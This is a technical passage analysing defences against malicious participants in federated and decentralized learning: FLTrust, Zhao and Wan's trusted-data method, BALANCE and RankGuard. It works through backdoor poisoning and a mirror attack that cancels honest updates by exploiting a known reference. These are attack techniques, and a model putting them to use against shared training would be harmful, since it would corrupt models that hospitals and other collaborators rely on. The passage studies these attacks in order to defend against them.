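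Krum kept the backdoor out while fewer than half of the participants had contaminated data, as did FreqFed, a filter that looks for unusual frequency patterns in updates. Both failed once most participants had contaminated data. Zhao and colleagues didn't test filtering against a trusted reference, which in principle doesn't need a clean majority. But if the initiator had trained on the same contaminated public text, its reference model would also contain the backdoor.

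Zhao and colleagues also measured how the backdoor develops during training. At first, affected participants' updates move further and further from those of clean participants. Once the model has learned the backdoor, the two groups' updates become similar again.

A threshold that rises during training, as in the initiator scheme, would then be loosest when the backdoor is easiest to detect. By the time the threshold became strict, the backdoor could already be in the global model, and the initiator would start each round from that model too.

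## What the initiator's own data can and cannot vouch for

A filter that uses a trusted reference can work even when most participants are malicious, but the reference can be no better than the data used to train it.

### Choosing between groups that look equally honest

Suppose six participants send updates, three close to (2, 2) and three close to (2, −2). One group is honest, and the other imitates it with the sign of the second entry flipped. If the groups swapped roles, the server would receive the same six vectors, so any rule that chooses correctly in one case chooses wrongly in the other. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) uses this kind of symmetry to explain why nobody can reliably estimate an average once half the data may be false. If only a fifth of the participants are honest, the attackers can form four groups of the same size as the honest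 one, which leaves the server with five candidates instead of two.

The server may still be able to produce a short list of candidates that includes a good one, which is called list-decodable learning. False vectors that resemble the honest ones can't move an estimate far, and those that differ a lot form separate clusters. The server can then use a few trusted examples to choose among the candidates, an approach Charikar and colleagues call semi-verified learning. They expect the number of trusted examples needed to grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so choosing among 25 takes about twice as many as choosing among five.

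The trusted examples can be enough to choose between groups of updates even if the update computed from them is imprecise. An initiator with very little data might compute an update of (1.2, 2.9), which is 1.2 away from (2, 2) and 5.0 away from (2, −2). The initiator would therefore choose the group near (2, 2), whose average may well be more accurate than its own update.

Trusted data can matter even when most participants are honest. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, describe how differences between honest participants lower the share of malicious ones that a server can tolerate without outside information. They measure the differences with two constants, G and B, such that

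average of |gᵢ − g|² ≤ G² + B² × |g|²

where gᵢ is an honest participant's gradient and g is the average of the honest gradients. No guarantee is possible if the malicious share exceeds 1/(B² + 2). That limit is a half when B is zero, a quarter when B² is 2 and a tenth when B² is 8. In a consortium of ten hospitals with very different patients, one malicious hospital could therefore be enough to rule out any guarantee.

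### FLTrust's convergence theorem

The theorem that Cao and colleagues prove for FLTrust, mentioned earlier, limits how far the global model can end up from the best one. It covers training with one local step per round, under these assumptions:

- The expected loss is strongly convex, which means that it has a single valley whose curvature is at least μ in every direction. Its gradient changes at most L times as fast as the parameters.
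- Gradients computed from the data rarely take extreme values.
- The root dataset and every participant's dataset are independent samples from the same distribution.

Neural networks violate the assumption that the loss has a single minimum, and participants' data don't all come from the same distribution when a children's hospital joins a consortium of general hospitals.

With high probability, the theorem gives

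|wₜ − w*| ≤ (1 − ρ)ᵗ × |w₀ − w*| + 12αΔ₁/ρ

where wₜ is the global model after t rounds, w* is the best model and α is the learning rate. Δ₁ reflects the small size of the root dataset and is roughly proportional to √(d/N), for d parameters and N root examples. If ρ is between 0 and 1, the first term shrinks in every round, and the model ends up within 12αΔ₁/ρ of the best one.

However, ρ is never positive. Its definition is

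ρ = 1 − √(1 − μ²/(4L²)) − 24αΔ₂ − 2αL

where Δ₂ is another error term that shrinks as the root dataset grows. The proof obtains the square root by setting α to μ/(2L²). With L = 1 and μ = 0.5, α is 0.25. Even with unlimited root data, ρ is then 1 − 0.968 − 0.5 = −0.468, so the first term grows by 47% per round. A smaller learning rate doesn't help, because it also brings the square root closer to 1, and ρ stays negative. The cause is the loose limit on the combined gradient described earlier, which allows an error twice as long as the true gradient. Cao and colleagues don't discuss this problem, which follows from their formulas.

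A weaker guarantee does hold, because the average of the accepted updates has a positive cosine with the reference. If the reference points in exactly the right direction, a small enough step along that average lowers the loss. But the cosine can be arbitrarily close to zero, so there is no minimum rate of progress. A threshold above zero would guarantee one. For example, if the updates and the reference all have the same length, a threshold of 0.5 ensures that the average moves at least half as far in the reference's direction as the reference does.

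Even if the theorem were repaired, its bound would probably still include the Δ₁ term, which depends on the root dataset but not on how much data the honest participants hold. Such a bound can't show that collaboration is better than training on the root dataset alone.

### Using trusted data only where participants disagree

As mentioned earlier, Zhao and Wan make the same objection to the distance filter, Zeno and Zeno++, whose errors also grow with √(d/N).

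The square root comes from adding up many small errors. Suppose each entry of a single example's gradient has a standard deviation of 1. An average over 50 examples is then off by about 0.14 in each entry, so the whole vector is off by about 0.7 with 25 parameters and about 2 with 200. If the true gradient has length 1, a participant that sent it exactly would have a cosine of only about 0.45 with the 200-parameter reference, and a threshold of 0.5 would reject that participant. Real gradients probably vary much less in most directions, which may be why FLTrust works with 100 root examples and more than 100,000 parameters.

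The method of Zhao and Wan relies on trusted data in only a few directions:

1. The server finds the p directions in which the participants' gradients are most spread out.
2. If the spread exceeds a cut-off in all p of them, it removes some of the gradients that lie furthest out in those directions and starts again.
3. Otherwise, it uses the trusted data's average in those p directions and the remaining participants' average in all the others.

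Suppose half of the participants send gradients near (2, 1, 3) and the other half near (2, 1, −3), and the trusted data give a rough estimate of (1.4, 1.5, 2.6). The participants disagree only about the third entry, so with p = 1 the result takes that entry from the trusted data and the other two from the participants, giving (2, 1, 2.6). If the true gradient is (2, 1, 3), the error is 0.4, compared with 0.88 for the trusted data alone.

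To move the average far in some direction, an attacker has to send gradients that lie far out in that direction. This increases the spread, so the server either removes those gradients or uses trusted data in that direction. The proof requires p, the number of directions, to be more than 8/α, where α is now the honest share of participants. If 30% are honest, 27 directions are enough, however many parameters the model has.

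Zhao and Wan also prove that no method can do much better when trusted examples are very scarce. The table shows the smallest error any method can guarantee, as a multiple of σ, the largest standard deviation of honest gradients in any direction.

| Honest share | Attacker corrupts participants at random | Attacker chooses whom to corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 7.1 |

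The method matches these limits up to a constant factor. It does worse against an attacker who chooses whom to corrupt, because the attacker can remove particular honest gradients and leave the rest unrepresentative.

The lower limits apply only with very few trusted examples, at most five when 30% of participants are honest and the model has 25,450 parameters. An initiator with thousands of examples might do better. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) reports that earlier work left the best rates for semi-verified learning as an open question. It also notes that earlier list-decoding methods produced only rough candidates, so even using the trusted examples to choose the best candidate gave a rough final estimate.

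Zhao and Wan tested their method on linear regression, dividing 50,000 artificial examples among 500 machines and giving the server 50 trusted examples. They had 350 of the machines send random vectors. With 25 parameters, the new method converged about as well as Zeno and a distance filter, possibly because the proof's 27 directions would cover such a model completely. The new method was clearly better with 50 parameters. With 100 or more, it still worked, but the older methods did not converge to a reasonable model. When only 150 machines were malicious, all three methods worked, and the new one was still the best.

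A repeat of the test on handwritten digits used a small neural network and again 50 trusted examples. With 70% of the machines malicious, the distance filter failed to find the right direction in the first ten iterations and never caught up. Zeno did much better, and the new method did best.

But random vectors are a weak attack, and the theory doesn't cover a network of this size well. Its error bound is independent of the number of parameters only if the number of machines grows in proportion to the number of parameters. For the digit network, with 25,450 parameters and 500 machines, the theorem requires a cut-off about 340 times as high as it would with unlimited machines. Zhao and Wan acknowledge that they have no good bound for this situation. The theory would apply even less well to a consortium of ten hospitals training a neural network.

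Trusted data can also speed up training. Gaucher and colleagues propose a method in which the server further optimises a trusted participant's loss between rounds, using everyone's gradients to correct for the difference between that loss and the overall one. If all participants have m examples of the same kind, this can reduce the number of rounds by a factor of up to roughly √m, or 100 for 10,000 examples. The server still needs a robust rule to combine the gradients, so the method requires an honest majority.

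### An attacker who knows the reference

Zhao and Wan's proof assumes that the attacker doesn't know the trusted data, and a simple attack shows why. For every honest update u, an attacker who knows the reference r can send the mirror image, 2r − u. Suppose the reference is (1, 0):

| Sender | Update | Length | Distance from reference | Cosine with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest participant | (1, 0.5) | 1.12 | 0.5 | 0.894 |
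| Malicious participant | (1, −0.5) | 1.12 | 0.5 | 0.894 |

No test of angle, distance or length can tell the two updates apart. Their average is (1, 0), which is the reference, so the attacker has cancelled what the honest participant added. If an attacker mirrors half of the updates like this, no method can be more accurate than using the trusted data alone.

In this attack, the honest update and its mirror image are always the same distance from the reference. Their cosine similarities to the reference match exactly only if the difference between the honest update and the reference is perpendicular to the reference, as it is here. If the honest update were (1.2, 0.5), it would score 0.92 and its mirror image, (0.8, −0.5), would score 0.85. A threshold between those scores would reject only the mirror image, but it would reject the honest participant if the honest update were (0.8, −0.5).

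A successful mirror attack leaves the model no worse than one based on the reference alone. Falling back to that level is a serious loss for a server with 100 examples and a smaller one for an initiator with 10,000. The attack does the most damage where honest participants differ from the initiator, so it would cancel what the model could learn about children from a children's hospital's data.

The attacker needs to know or predict the honest updates, and it needs about one malicious participant for each honest one. If four honest participants send (1, 0.5), a single malicious participant has to send (1, −2) to cancel their second components. That update has a cosine of 0.45 with the reference, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject it.

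In FLTrust, the server can keep its update secret, but in the initiator scheme, a malicious participant can work out the direction of the initiator's parameters before uploading its own, as explained earlier. It can also estimate their length from a model it has trained honestly, so it could send a mirror image in the same round. If the server collected everyone's parameters before sending out the reference, participants would learn the reference too late to use it in that round. But the reference may change little between rounds late in training, so an old one could be good enough for an attack.

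### When the initiator's data are bad

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if somebody poisons the root dataset. This could happen if the server collects the data from the internet, or if an insider tampers with it. They argue that a company can avoid the risk cheaply by having its employees produce and label 100 examples by hand. Doing this by hand is harder for an initiator with 10,000 examples or more, as in the experiments of Edemacu and colleagues.

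A bad reference can make a filter select the wrong participants. Suppose the right update is (1, 0), but the initiator has many wrong labels and computes (0.28, 0.96). An honest participant that sends (1, 0) gets a similarity score of 0.28, while one that shares the initiator's wrong labels and sends (0, 1) gets 0.96. With a threshold of 0.5, the server rejects the honest participant and averages the initiator's update with the mislabeled one. The result, (0.14, 0.98), is further from the right direction than the initiator's own update.

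Many rejections could mean that either the initiator or most of the participants are unreliable. The initiator can't tell which by testing the model on its own data if the same errors affect its test examples. Participants are better able to check, since each can compare the global model with one it trains alone and leave if the global model is worse. But this protects only the participants who check, and only against faults that their own test data can reveal, so it doesn't protect them against backdoors.

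Several initiators could share the role. Suppose each has a 10% chance of having bad data, independently of the others, and the server uses three. How they combine their judgments makes a large difference:

| Rule | Chance that bad references can decide who passes |
|---|---|
| One initiator | 10% |
| Three initiators, and one approval is enough | 27% |
| Three initiators, and two must approve | 3% |

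Accepting anyone whom at least one of the three initiators approves excludes fewer participants with unusual data, since only one initiator has to resemble them. It also lets any bad initiator admit harmful models. Requiring two approvals is safer but excludes more participants with unusual data. The 3% figure depends on the faults being independent, which they wouldn't be if all three hospitals used the same faulty scanner software.

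If the initiator role rotates among ten participants and one of them is bad, that participant will lead a tenth of the rounds. Later rounds might repair ordinary errors, but rotation protects less well against deliberate attacks because a single round can be enough to insert a backdoor.

Cao and colleagues suggest, as future work, a hierarchy of trust in which more trusted parts of the root dataset have more influence. A consortium could apply the same idea to initiators, for example by giving more weight to a hospital whose records have passed an outside audit.

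### Every participant as its own reference

Each participant can judge the others by how close their models are to its own, instead of relying on an initiator. BALANCE, the distance filter of Fang and colleagues, works this way.

In the main experiment on handwritten digits, 20 participants each exchanged models with ten neighbours, and four of the 20 were malicious. About 80% of each participant's images came from a single class. The table shows the highest error rate among the honest participants.

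| Method | No attack | Seven attacks |
|---|---|---|
| BALANCE | 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.11 |
| FLTrust, adapted to use each participant's own model | 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.90 |
| Plain averaging | 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.91 |

A participant that trained alone could have an error as high as 0.29, so collaborating through BALANCE was worthwhile even under attack. BALANCE's error was still at most 0.14 when each participant had only three classes of digit. It also withstood an adaptive attack in which 80% of participants were malicious.

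The adapted FLTrust is the closest of these methods to the initiator scheme, because it computes the cosine between whole models. It accepts any neighbour with a positive cosine and rescales the neighbour's model to the length of the participant's own. Under two of the attacks, its error was 0.88 and 0.90. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the differences between participants' data, which they think made the filter reject many honest neighbours. The filter must also have let harmful models through, because a participant that rejected every neighbour would be training alone and have an error of about 0.29 at worst. Whole models can easily have a positive cosine when they all share a starting point.

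BALANCE's guarantee requires the honest participants to remain connected to one another when the malicious ones are removed, because an honest participant with only malicious neighbours has nobody to learn from.

*Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (Zhang, Qian et al., 2026) lists BALANCE among the methods whose theoretical error never falls to zero. The paper proposes a method that tries to identify malicious neighbours. Participants first train for a while with an existing robust method, then compare gradients computed on held-back data. Each participant permanently cuts its links from suspicious neighbours and continues training with the rest. In theory, this removes the remaining error, but the proof assumes that fewer than half of the participants are malicious and that all honest participants have data from the same distribution. A children's hospital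 would have data from a different distribution, and a wrong decision would exclude it permanently, whereas the initiator scheme would exclude it for only one round.

A participant can also use its own data to test how well other models perform. *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* (Gregoriadis, de Vos and colleagues, June 2026) does this for search engines with a method called RankGuard. Users train models to rank search results and send the models directly to one another. When a user's device receives a model, it checks whether that model explains the user's past clicks better than the user's current model does. People tend to click on whatever is at the top, so clicks on highly ranked results count for less.

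The device computes the improvement for each past search and combines the results into

t = √(number of searches) × average improvement / standard deviation

The received model then gets a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−4t)) in an average with the user's own. If the average improvement is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.2, then after 100 searches t is 1 and the weight is 0.98. After only four searches, the evidence is weaker, so t is 0.2 and the weight is 0.69.

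Gregoriadis and colleagues simulated 100 users, 20 of them malicious. The table shows the quality of honest users' rankings on one of four datasets when the simulated users clicked on all relevant results. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Method | Malicious users train on clicks on irrelevant results | Malicious users make small shifts to honest models | Malicious users send enlarged, reversed updates |
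|---|---|---|---|
| RankGuard | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| FLTrust, with the user's own update as the reference | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Averaging with every model received | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Users who trained alone reached 0.33, so under the reversed updates FLTrust was slightly worse than not collaborating. This version of FLTrust handled one received model at a time and did not use the cosine as a weight, so it fully accepted any model with a positive cosine.

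RankGuard depends on how reliable the user's own record is. On another dataset, where users clicked on many results fairly indiscriminately, training alone gave 0.29 and RankGuard gave 0.27 to 0.30. A rule that compared participants with one another reached 0.43 when malicious users trained on irrelevant clicks, but fell to 0.02 against small shifts to honest models. Noisy private data can therefore be a worse guide than the other participants, at least against a simple attack.

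An attacker who knew a user's click history could design a harmful model that passed the test. Under this attack, ranking quality was 0.28 after 17,500 searches across the network, below the level of users who trained alone. Gregoriadis and colleagues largely solved this by testing each model on a new random 20% of the user's history, so the attacker no longer knew which clicks would count. This raised quality to more than 0.40, but it worked only once users had made about 80 to 150 searches each, and the attacker had the advantage until then.

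Private references did not always remove the need for an honest majority. When half of the users were malicious and sent reversed updates, quality stalled at about 0.25 for users who typically looked for a single result, compared with about 0.40 when fewer users were malicious.

BALANCE and RankGuard both require participants to read one another's models, which the initiator scheme tries to prevent. A private version would also need many more comparisons. With 20 parties, using a separate reference for each party requires 380 similarity scores per round, compared with 19 when only the initiator's reference is used.
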